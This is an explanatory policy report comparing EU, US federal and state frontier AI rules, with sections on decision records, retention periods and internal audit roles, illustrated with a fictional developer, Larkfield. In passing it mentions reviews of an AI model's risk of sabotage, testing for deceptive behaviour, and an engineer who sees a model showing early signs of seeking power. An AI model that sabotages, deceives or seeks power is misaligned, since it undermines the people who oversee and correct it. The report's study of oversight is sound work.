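Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither the revision nor two rival proposals override stronger state laws.

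All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they would affect a company's internal decisions differently. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on private verifiers, so the developer and the verifier it hires would still make most of the judgements about risk. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses verifiers but requires approval before a company may release an advanced model. Larkfield's executives could still withhold such a model under that bill, but they would need approval to release it.

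The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Developers would have to meet government standards. The draft is the only one of the three proposals to deal directly with AI systems that carry out AI research. A federal centre for AI standards could require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the proposals, but criticise the 18-month delay before most of it would take effect.

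### The White House accord

American developers have also promised to introduce some of these arrangements without a law requiring them. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

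The original accord had no dates, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

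The order of these steps is awkward because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Unlike the state laws, however, the accord gives the auditor a route to the board, as Schuett recommended for internal audit.

### The main rules compared

| | EU (Article 55 and the Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
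|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Pending in committee |
| Who needs a framework | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue of $500 million or more | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
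| Core duty | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable under the company's justified criteria | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and comply with it |
| Usual deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | AI Office can examine the company and its model; independent evaluators usually test the model | No audit required | No audit required | Yearly compliance audit; verifier's report at least every six months for the largest developers |
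| Main enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorneys general; the Secretary of Commerce issues emergency orders |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

### Existence, compliance and adequacy

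The White House accord mainly calls for companies to have a team, an auditor, a set of standards and a board committee. A company could meet every December deadline before anyone had checked any of its decisions. California and New York go further by legally requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. Neither state assigns an outsider to regularly judge whether a framework is good enough, although New York's department may move in that direction through its rules.

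In the EU, the AI Office can make that judgement. It can reject a signatory's reasons for accepting a risk, test the model and ask the Commission to intervene. The FRONTIER bill would give the task to licensed verifiers, but only at very large developers. Other large developers would only have their compliance audited. The MONITOR and SAFE proposals go furthest because the outside judgement would come before release.

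An outsider also needs a standard for judging safeguards, and the one in the July bill is permissive. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Larkfield's update had a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage and would bring its users benefits worth $1 billion. The expected damage would be $100 million, a tenth of the benefits, so the verifier could approve the release. Under the EU Code, Larkfield would instead have to explain why a one in a thousand chance of such a disaster was acceptable.

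## What must be recorded, and how long must it be kept?

An outsider who wants to know whether a developer followed its own framework must rely mostly on documents. Technical documentation describes how the developer built and tested a model, for regulators and companies that build on it. Public summaries give everyone else a shorter account. A decision record lets a later reader, such as an auditor or a new head of safety, find out why the company went ahead and who decided. The current rules cover technical documentation in much more detail than decision records.

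### Technical documentation

The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as Larkfield's hiring tool, must write the technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 11*, which incorporates the July 2026 amendments, now lets small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", the next size up, use a simplified form.

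The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, from the system's intended purpose to the plan for monitoring it after sale. Larkfield would have to explain its key design choices and the assumptions behind them, and record any trade-offs it made in meeting the Act's requirements. For example, its engineers might find that hiding career breaks from the tool makes it fairer but less accurate. The people responsible for each test report must date and sign it. An investigator could use these signatures to identify who vouched for a test, but not who decided to sell the tool.

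Article 53 of the EU AI Act also requires Larkfield to keep a file on how it trained, tested and evaluated the underlying model, and to show the file to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The Act's *Annex XI* sets the file's minimum contents, which depend partly on the model's size and risk. Larkfield must give separate information to companies that build on the model, so that they can understand what the model can and can't do.

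The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form to make documentation easier. Crosses beside each item show who may see it.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
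| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Reasons for key training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The developer must give the last group its information without waiting for a request. Authorities must request theirs and state the legal basis and purpose. The Code encourages developers to publish parts of the form but does not require it.

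One item on the form, "Decision rationale", covers how and why the developer made its key design choices in training, with a recommended length of 200 words. Larkfield's choice to train its update on hacking exercises would probably belong there. But Larkfield only has to complete the form by the time the model goes on the market, and the form is for outsiders, so the company's own testers would have had no warning from it. The form also has no space for the release decision.

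The form does ask for evidence of the model's identity. If customers download the model, the developer can give a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. If customers use the model over the internet, the developer can give a web address instead. At Larkfield, the address would have stayed the same after the late retraining.

### Model cards and system cards

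Public documentation of AI models was originally meant to show which groups of people a model might work poorly for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers release each model with a page or two on its intended uses, test data and performance for different groups. One of its examples was a smile detector that often wrongly classified older men as smiling, a problem that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

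Developers later began publishing *system cards*, which also cover the safeguards and other software around a model. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 ran to dozens of pages and described tests by outside experts.

*California SB 53* (2025) has since made part of this voluntary practice compulsory. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card or model card with the required contents is enough. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. According to DWT, New York's amended act imposes the same duties. Under the EU Code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

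A summary can leave out the most important fact. Larkfield could report only the average of its two test runs, which was under the limit, and omit the run that reached eleven. California bans developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Larkfield's lawyers could therefore argue that an average is a normal way to report repeated tests.

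California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect security or trade secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how testers got a model to attack a network could help a criminal do the same. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text. In the EU, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. Regulators therefore see more than the public, but independent researchers still have little to examine. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found little or no public documentation written by companies for real systems under the AI Act, and suggested confidentiality or legal privilege as possible reasons.

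Researchers therefore mostly measure what companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

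The fall does not show that every company became more secretive, because the researchers changed some of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully describing poor safety tests.

In a larger study, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, but often left out limitations and evaluation results. Most of these models were not at the frontier and many came from small teams, so the study is weak evidence about large companies. But it suggests that a template alone doesn't get people to write about a model's faults.

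### The Model Report and key decisions

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind model cards, proposes a method for auditing an AI system inside the company before launch. The auditors define what they will examine, map how the system works and who is building it, and collect documents such as model cards. They then test the system, weigh the risks and recommend what to do. The auditors keep their documents in an "algorithmic design history file", modelled on the design history file of medical device makers.

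In Raji and colleagues' version, the file would show that developers had followed the company's own AI principles rather than a regulation, and no regulator would inspect it. They illustrated the method with hypothetical products, including a smile-triggered photo booth, so the paper explains how such an audit could work but offers no evidence that it prevents harm.

The closest equivalent in current frontier rules is the Model Report, which signatories of the EU Code send to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, describe how it decided to proceed, and say whether outside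 evaluators influenced the decision.

For Larkfield's update, one such condition might be that a customer connects the model to software for scanning networks. Writing this down before release gives the monitoring team something specific to look for and makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

Larkfield would have had trouble leaving the eleven out of its Model Report, because Measure 7.3 requires all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. A company that follows this rule can't choose only flattering examples.

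Larkfield could still leave out the safety reviewer's objection, because Measure 7.2 does not expressly require the developer to name the person who decided or to report disagreement. It could write that management had approved the release after considering the test results and consulting safety staff. That would be true, but the AI Office would not learn that the reviewer had asked for six more weeks.

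The developer must normally give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the developer must still send without delay its reasons for proceeding.

#### Keeping the reasons up to date

Documents go out of date as models and their uses change. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a model card that still reports a 3 per cent rate of invented answers after the real rate has risen to 9 per cent.

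Measure 7.6 requires a new version of the Model Report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. Grounds include further training, new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. A near miss with another company's similar model can also count. Each new version needs a number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why.

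A developer that deliberately makes a material change to a model must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. Larkfield's late retraining could easily have made the update more useful to attackers, but the company would decide for itself whether the change was material. An engineer who thinks of the change as a small fix for customers may never ask whether it is material.

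Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or meets the Code's criteria for being as safe as a model already shown to be safe.

#### What counts as a key decision?

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their assessment and reduction of systemic risks, and to show them to the AI Office on request. The Code does not define "key". The decision to average the two test runs should qualify, because it determined whether Larkfield's update was over the limit. However, the people present might have seen it as a detail of how to present a table.

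Developers don't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This avoids duplicate paperwork, since much of the evidence already exists in test reports and minutes. But someone may assemble the account of a decision months later, after the outcome is known. If a decision was made only in a phone call, there would be no record to compile. Larkfield could meet the requirement more reliably by writing a short record on the day of each important decision.

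### How long developers must keep records

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their files for ten years. Each member state must decide how authorities can access those files if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, high-risk systems must also record logs automatically, and these must be kept for at least six months. The other retention periods come from the EU Code and the two state laws.

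| Record | Minimum period | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and quality management documents for high-risk systems | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into use | Article 18, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Automatic logs from high-risk systems | 6 months | AI Act |
| Old versions of the Model Documentation | Until 10 years after the model goes on the market | EU Code, Measure 1.1 |
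| Detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its use in AI systems, its evaluations and its safeguards | 10 years after the model goes on the market | EU Code, Measure 10.1 |
| Key decisions on systemic risk, and reasons for choosing particular methods | None stated | EU Code, Measure 10.1 |
| Information on serious incidents | 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | EU Code, Measure 9.4 |
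| Unredacted originals of published documents | 5 years | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 |

The Code of Practice gives no retention period for records of key decisions, which is easy to overlook. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years. In the Code itself, the ten-year sentence comes after the list of technical descriptions and before the passage on key decisions. A cautious developer would keep both kinds of record for ten years, but the AI Office might struggle to penalise one that did not.

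The ten years also run from the date a model goes on the market, so the period would never start if a developer used a powerful model only for its own research.

The five-year rule in California's SB 53 covers only material that the developer removed from a published document, so it does not require the developer to keep an internal email about a disputed test. SB 53 does not specify when the five years begin. If they begin on publication, a developer could delete the original of a redacted document while the model was still in use. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the full safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as the model was available plus another five years.

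Keeping more records of a widely used model can leave investigators with more logs than any team could read. Investigators can search for particular accounts or dates and read a sample of the rest. They can also use AI to read documents, and there is some evidence that this works.

Marino and colleagues used a language model to write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems. Three legal experts rated each extract from 1 to 5 for compliance with one article of the AI Act, and ten AI models then did the same. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating for all but seven extracts. A weaker model, o3 mini, rated 54 per cent of the extracts more leniently than the experts did. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

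The experts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.651 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. They rated one extract on credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. Part of the difficulty is therefore that lawyers disagree about what the Act requires, and reading faster won't resolve that disagreement.

Paul and Nandy tested automated checks on two company systems, an advice chatbot and a program that generates content. The checks found everything a manual audit had found and took about 75 per cent less labour. However, Paul and Nandy tested only two cases and designed the checks themselves. Neither study tested whether software could detect a decision that nobody had written down.

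### A decision record for Larkfield

The record below shows what Larkfield could have written two weeks before release. The names and dates are fictional, like the company.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the update to all customers on 17 March with the existing safeguards. |
| Decided by | Ruth Calder, chief executive. |
| Written | 3 March, 16:20. Staff may add to this record but can't edit earlier entries. |
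| Version | The version tested in February, identified by the hash of its files. |
| Evidence seen | The full test report. The update completed 11 of 40 test attacks on 24 February and 8 on 26 February. The current model completes 4. |
| Worrying result | The first run was over our limit of 10. With only two runs, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 13, so we have not shown that the update is below the limit. |
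| Rule applied | Our framework has no rule for repeated runs. We chose to use the average, 9.5, after seeing the scores. |
| Not tested | Attacks lasting more than four hours, although the update can work for longer than that. |
| Alternative | Wait six weeks and build stronger safeguards. |
| Objection | Owen Pryce, safety reviewer: "One run is over the limit. We are averaging because the average suits us. I would wait." |
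| Reasons for going ahead | Joan Tickell, head of product, says a delay would break a contract with our largest customer. The existing safeguards stopped most of the test attacks when we switched them on. I accept that some risk remains. |
| Conditions for reversal | Testers will repeat the test five times by 12 March. If the average of all seven runs is 10 or more, we will not release. Any change to the model's files cancels this approval. After release, we will restore the old version if anyone uses the update in a confirmed attack. |
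| Who can reverse it | Before release, Owen Pryce can stop it if a condition is met. Afterwards, the engineer on call can restore the old version without asking anyone. |
| Review | 14 April, by the safety committee. |
| What happened | To be completed at the review. |

The range in the "worrying result" entry comes from treating the two runs as 80 separate attempts, of which 19 succeeded. That is a success rate of about 24 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 33 per cent, or about 6 to 13 successes per run of 40 attempts. The calculation is rough because the attacks differ in difficulty, but it shows why an average of 9.5 is weak evidence that the update is below a limit of 10.

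A reader can criticise Calder for putting a contract ahead of a safety reviewer's advice and for accepting a rule that her staff had chosen after seeing the results. These criticisms are possible only because the record contains those facts. The conditions make her decision better than a simple approval, since five more runs would narrow the uncertainty before release.

### What an investigator could reconstruct

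Suppose Larkfield's engineer still retrained the update on 14 March, the release went ahead, and criminals used the model to break into a hospital's network in May. From the record, an investigator could establish that Calder made the decision and knew about the eleven, and could read Pryce's objection in his own words. The investigator could also compare the hash in the record with the files on sale and find that Larkfield had released a different version, which nobody had approved under the record's terms.

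The investigator could also check whether the five extra runs took place and what they showed. If the on-call engineer had seen signs of the attack and done nothing, she could not claim she lacked the authority to act.

The record would leave other questions open. It does not mention the hacking exercises in the training material, because the testers did not know about them. The investigator might find them in the Model Documentation Form, but might never think to look there. The record also can't show whether the contract was the real reason for the hurry, or what Tickell said to Pryce on the phone before he wrote his objection. If testers had done a third run in February and left it out, the investigator would need Larkfield's computer logs to discover it. Nobody could be sure that six weeks of extra work would have stopped the attack.

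Staff who expect a regulator to read their records may protect themselves by describing every risk as "considered" and every objection as "resolved". Larkfield's format makes this harder, because the objector writes his own entry and the record includes the raw scores. The fixed date and time also stop anyone from improving the recorded reasons after an accident. These measures would give an investigator facts to compare with other evidence, though they won't make people honest about their motives.

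Legal exposure is a more serious obstacle. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents, and Pryce's sentence about the average would be very useful to the hospital's lawyers, so a company lawyer might advise staff to discuss such things by phone rather than in writing. The European Commission's Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that statement does not cover decision records and would not stop an American court from treating one as evidence.

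Lawmakers could give more legal protection to a developer's analysis of what went wrong after an AI incident. In 2005 Congress gave American hospitals a legal privilege for safety analyses that they send to registered patient safety organisations, although it does not cover patients' ordinary medical records. A similar privilege for AI developers should probably not cover records of the original release decision, because injured people would lose the best evidence of what the company knew if it did.

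A good record can also help the person who made the decision. Under rules like Britain's for senior bank managers, Calder could use hers to show that she took reasonable steps. A company that makes careless decisions may still be safer not recording them. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they generally do not punish it for never creating a record. A legal duty to create decision records would remove that advantage.

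## Who inside the company is responsible for what?

Before anyone can sign a decision record, the company must decide who has the authority to make the decision. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers this in more detail than the American state laws. Under its Commitment 8, signatories must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy "risk culture". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's safety and security chapter as a whole goes far beyond existing industry practice.

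### The four responsibilities in the Code

Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities and describes one way of assigning them. A company that assigns them this way, as far as its risks warrant, is presumed to have met the measure.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement | Simpler version for small and mid-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | One board member |
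| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers below them | The same |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking on them and carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive who does not also run research, product development or another core activity that may create the risk | At least one executive |
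| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and, where appropriate, outside auditors | The board periodically assesses the risk management itself |

The company spreads these responsibilities over up to five levels: the board or another independent body, senior executives, operational teams, internal auditors and outside auditors. The Code includes the auditors only "if available", but a signatory without an internal audit team or an equivalent would lose the presumption and have to convince the AI Office that its own arrangement was good enough.

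The most important condition is that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. At Larkfield, the head of product, Joan Tickell, may own the risks of the models she sells. This is sensible because she controls the schedule, and if a safety department owned the risks, she could treat them as somebody else's problem. But she can't also monitor how well she manages them, because she would be judging whether to delay her own sales.

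This separation is limited. Tickell and the monitoring executive would both normally report to the chief executive, Ruth Calder, and the presumed arrangement gives the monitoring executive no veto and no direct route to the board. Measure 8.1 also does not specify who approves a release. Larkfield could adopt the whole arrangement and still release an update that its safety committee had only "noted".

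The simpler version may cover more companies than its name suggests. EU law classifies companies by size partly by staff and turnover, so a laboratory with 200 employees, billions in investment and almost no sales might qualify.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the management body to check whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Testers often compete with researchers for computing power. Calder's decision record called for five more runs of the cyberattack test, which might tie up chips that another team wanted for training. Larkfield's testers also lacked information, because nobody had told them about the hacking exercises in the training material.

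Measure 8.3 gives examples of what a healthy risk culture looks like. Leaders explain the framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. In anonymous surveys, staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to. They use the internal reporting channels, and somebody acts on the reports. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year, and it doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it to be true.

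These examples are indicators, not separate duties, and some are hard to interpret. If nobody used Larkfield's reporting channel for a year, staff might have had no concerns, or they might have been afraid to report them. An anonymous survey could help distinguish the two, although a company that writes its own survey can avoid questions likely to reveal problems.

### The three lines model

The Code's arrangement closely resembles the *three lines model*, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Schuett reports that most listed companies have adopted it and that it is particularly popular in finance.

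The people who make and sell the product form the first line and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line supplies expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of the core business and gives the board an independent view. In a bank, for example, loan officers are in the first line, the team that validates the lending model is in the second, and the auditors who check that the validations took place are in the third. The Code calls the first line's job ownership, the second's support and monitoring, and the third's assurance.

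A board needs both a risk officer and an auditor because they provide different information. Larkfield's chief risk officer, if it had one, might report that the update completes an average of 9.5 of 40 test attacks. The head of internal audit would add that this figure comes from two runs and that staff chose the averaging rule after seeing the scores, so the board should not rely on it heavily.

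Banks have had mixed results with the model. In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had given them a false sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. An AI developer could easily have the same problem if its researchers are famous and its risk staff are new.

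Adding more reviewers does not always help either. Schuett warns that a board can suffer "assurance fatigue" when several groups report to it without coordinating, and that groups working in isolation can leave some subjects uncovered. He recommends that a developer's internal auditors, outside evaluators and other reviewers use the same terms and thresholds and combine their reports where they can.

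### Roles for Larkfield's release

The Code leaves companies to work out who does what in a particular decision. The table gives one possible answer for Larkfield's update.

| Task | Who does it | What they can do | What would defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Joan Tickell, head of product | Ask for a release date and make the commercial case | Choosing the tests or summarising the results |
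| Assess | Testers who report to a chief risk officer, a post Larkfield would have to create | Set the pass mark beforehand and report every run | Having trained the update, or earning a bonus from its launch |
| Object | Owen Pryce, safety reviewer, or any other employee | Write an objection that reaches the decision-maker unedited | Depending on Tickell for pay or promotion |
| Decide | Ruth Calder, chief executive | Approve or refuse the release and sign the record | Having proposed the release herself |
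| Overrule | The board's risk committee | Delay or stop a release that Calder has approved | Including executives among its members |
| Check | Head of internal audit | Examine whether everyone followed the framework, and report to the board | Having helped to write the framework or run the tests |

With these roles, Tickell could still phone Pryce and argue with him, but she would have no authority over his objection, which would go to Calder in Pryce's own words.

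The committee can stop a release but can't force one through, so more people must agree to approve a release than to block one. This will sometimes delay a safe and useful model. The delay seems acceptable for a model that might help attackers break into hospitals, because a company can release the model later but can't undo an attack.

Some combinations of roles are harmless. Pryce could help assess the update and also object to it, since both jobs require him to look for problems. The most dangerous combination, which is common in young companies, is a founder who runs the research and is also chief executive. If Calder did both, she would in effect be approving her own proposal. The chief risk officer would report to the person whose work they were meant to challenge, and only the risk committee could stop her. Larkfield should therefore let the chief risk officer speak to the committee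 without Calder in the room.

### The case for internal audit

In 2024, the leading developers did not appear, from public information, to have an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. Schuett argued that year that internal auditors could find weaknesses that other staff have little reason to look for. Auditors could ask why the company tests for some dangerous abilities and not others, sit in on discussions of the results, and hire outsiders to attack the company's security systems.

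Auditors could also check whether the company keeps its promises to pause when safeguards are inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. They may comply only on paper, which is why Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings and interview staff as well as read documents.

Employees could also take concerns to the internal auditors. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor does not answer to the research lead but still works for the company, so the engineer can explain the problem without making dangerous details public. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for auditors.

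Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. But well-run companies may be more willing to pay for auditors, so the studies do not show how much the auditors contribute. Schuett found no research on internal audit at frontier developers.

Schuett also sets out three limits. One is that audits take up researchers' time and can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that took weeks or months more to fix. He thinks such delays are good for society and perhaps for the company, since rushed launches are also expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

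Senior managers can also "capture" the auditors by influencing them informally, whatever the formal reporting lines are. For example, a head of audit who hopes for an executive job has a reason to please them. Schuett therefore sees outside auditors as an important complement to internal audit.

Finally, a good audit team is hard to staff because few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

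### Designing an audit function

Gomez and colleagues consider how a developer should set up its audit team, a question that Schuett left open. They start with what the team should examine, and compare audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance.

| | Model | Systems | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the model behave safely, and do the safety tests reflect how it really behaves? | Do access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in practice? | Do the right people decide, with the right information? |
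| How quickly findings go out of date | Quickly, as attackers find new ways round the safeguards | More slowly | Slowest |
| Cost | High, because it needs scarce AI safety specialists | Medium, because IT and security auditors already have most of the skills | Low, because it relies on interviews and documents |
| Disruption to releases | High | Medium | Low |
| What it can miss | Theft of the model's weights | How often attacks on the safeguards succeed | Technical controls that don't work |

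These ratings draw on auditing standards and experience in other industries, not on measurements at AI developers. They still suggest why one kind of audit would not have been enough at Larkfield. A model audit could have shown that two test runs were too few. A system audit could have revealed that abuse reports were going to spam and a deletion schedule was erasing the logs. A governance audit could have revealed that Tickell had overruled Pryce, but only if the auditors interviewed him, because neither of them had written it down.

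#### Staff from inside or outside

In-house auditors know how the company works, and using them keeps its secrets within its own security systems. Outsiders may not trust their findings, though, and an auditor recruited from the safety team could be checking controls they helped design. Companies can reduce that risk with a cooling-off period.

An outside firm looks more independent than an in-house team and can start sooner. The British bank Monzo, for example, used a fully outsourced team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. But an outside firm needs access to sensitive material, knows less about the company, and may want to sell it consulting services.

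Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. As an example of how to limit reviewers' access, they cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, an independent research organisation, based its review mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This protects secrets, but the reviewer has to rely on the company to answer accurately.

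#### How often to audit

In other industries, auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three models between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and Larkfield wanted to release its update in two. An audit team therefore can't approve each release, but it can check whether the people who approve releases follow a sound process.

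More frequent audits would take safety staff away from their work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for areas that change quickly or have just had a serious failure. Software could check some controls continuously, for example by comparing every released version with the one the testers approved, but the software would also need auditing.

#### What auditors can see

Gomez and colleagues divide the information auditors need into four types. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to be responsible. Procedural information describes how the controls should work, and operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff actually do. Technical information, which includes test results, system logs and the model's weights, is the most dangerous to share, because a thief with the weights could run the model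 without its safeguards.

Companies can reduce the danger by limiting access instead of refusing it. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, read the internal reasoning of two models, but limited how long and at what rate it could do so. If a company refuses necessary access, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to say openly that they can give only limited assurance.

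Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive called in November for independent auditors with "employee-like access" to AI companies. This access would remove much of the advantage that in-house auditors have. It would also increase the number of people who could leak or steal a model, so the auditors would need security as strict as the developer's own.

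### How five developers assign the roles

Companies differ widely in how clearly they say who decides. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the frameworks that developers had published by autumn 2025. The table shows the situation at that time, before the EU could enforce its rules and before California's law took effect.

| Developer | Who decided | Who advised or monitored | Who could overrule | Audits mentioned |
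|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust reviewed decisions | Security |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Board's Safety and Security Committee could reverse decisions | Security, by outside auditors |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, approved plans for responding to dangerous capabilities | AGI Safety Council | Not specified | Only as an example of a safeguard |
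| Meta | A leadership team with unnamed members | Research and product teams, and a mixed review group if needed | Not specified | None |
| xAI | Not defined | "Risk owners" for particular risks | Not specified | None |

OpenAI had the clearest chain of authority. Its Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders could reject the recommendation, and a board committee could reverse their decision. The advisory group could not block a release itself, so its influence depended on the board committee learning of a disagreement in time.

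At Meta, the research and product teams reviewed the assessment of risks from their own work. Meta's framework might have allowed an independent challenge through the mixed review group, but only "as needed". xAI's framework stated that a model's expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. That may be true in some cases, but with no named decision-maker, it was unclear who would weigh the two.

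The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists no head of internal audit at any of the five companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's audits concerned security, so they could have shown whether someone could steal a model, but not whether executives had ignored a reviewer.

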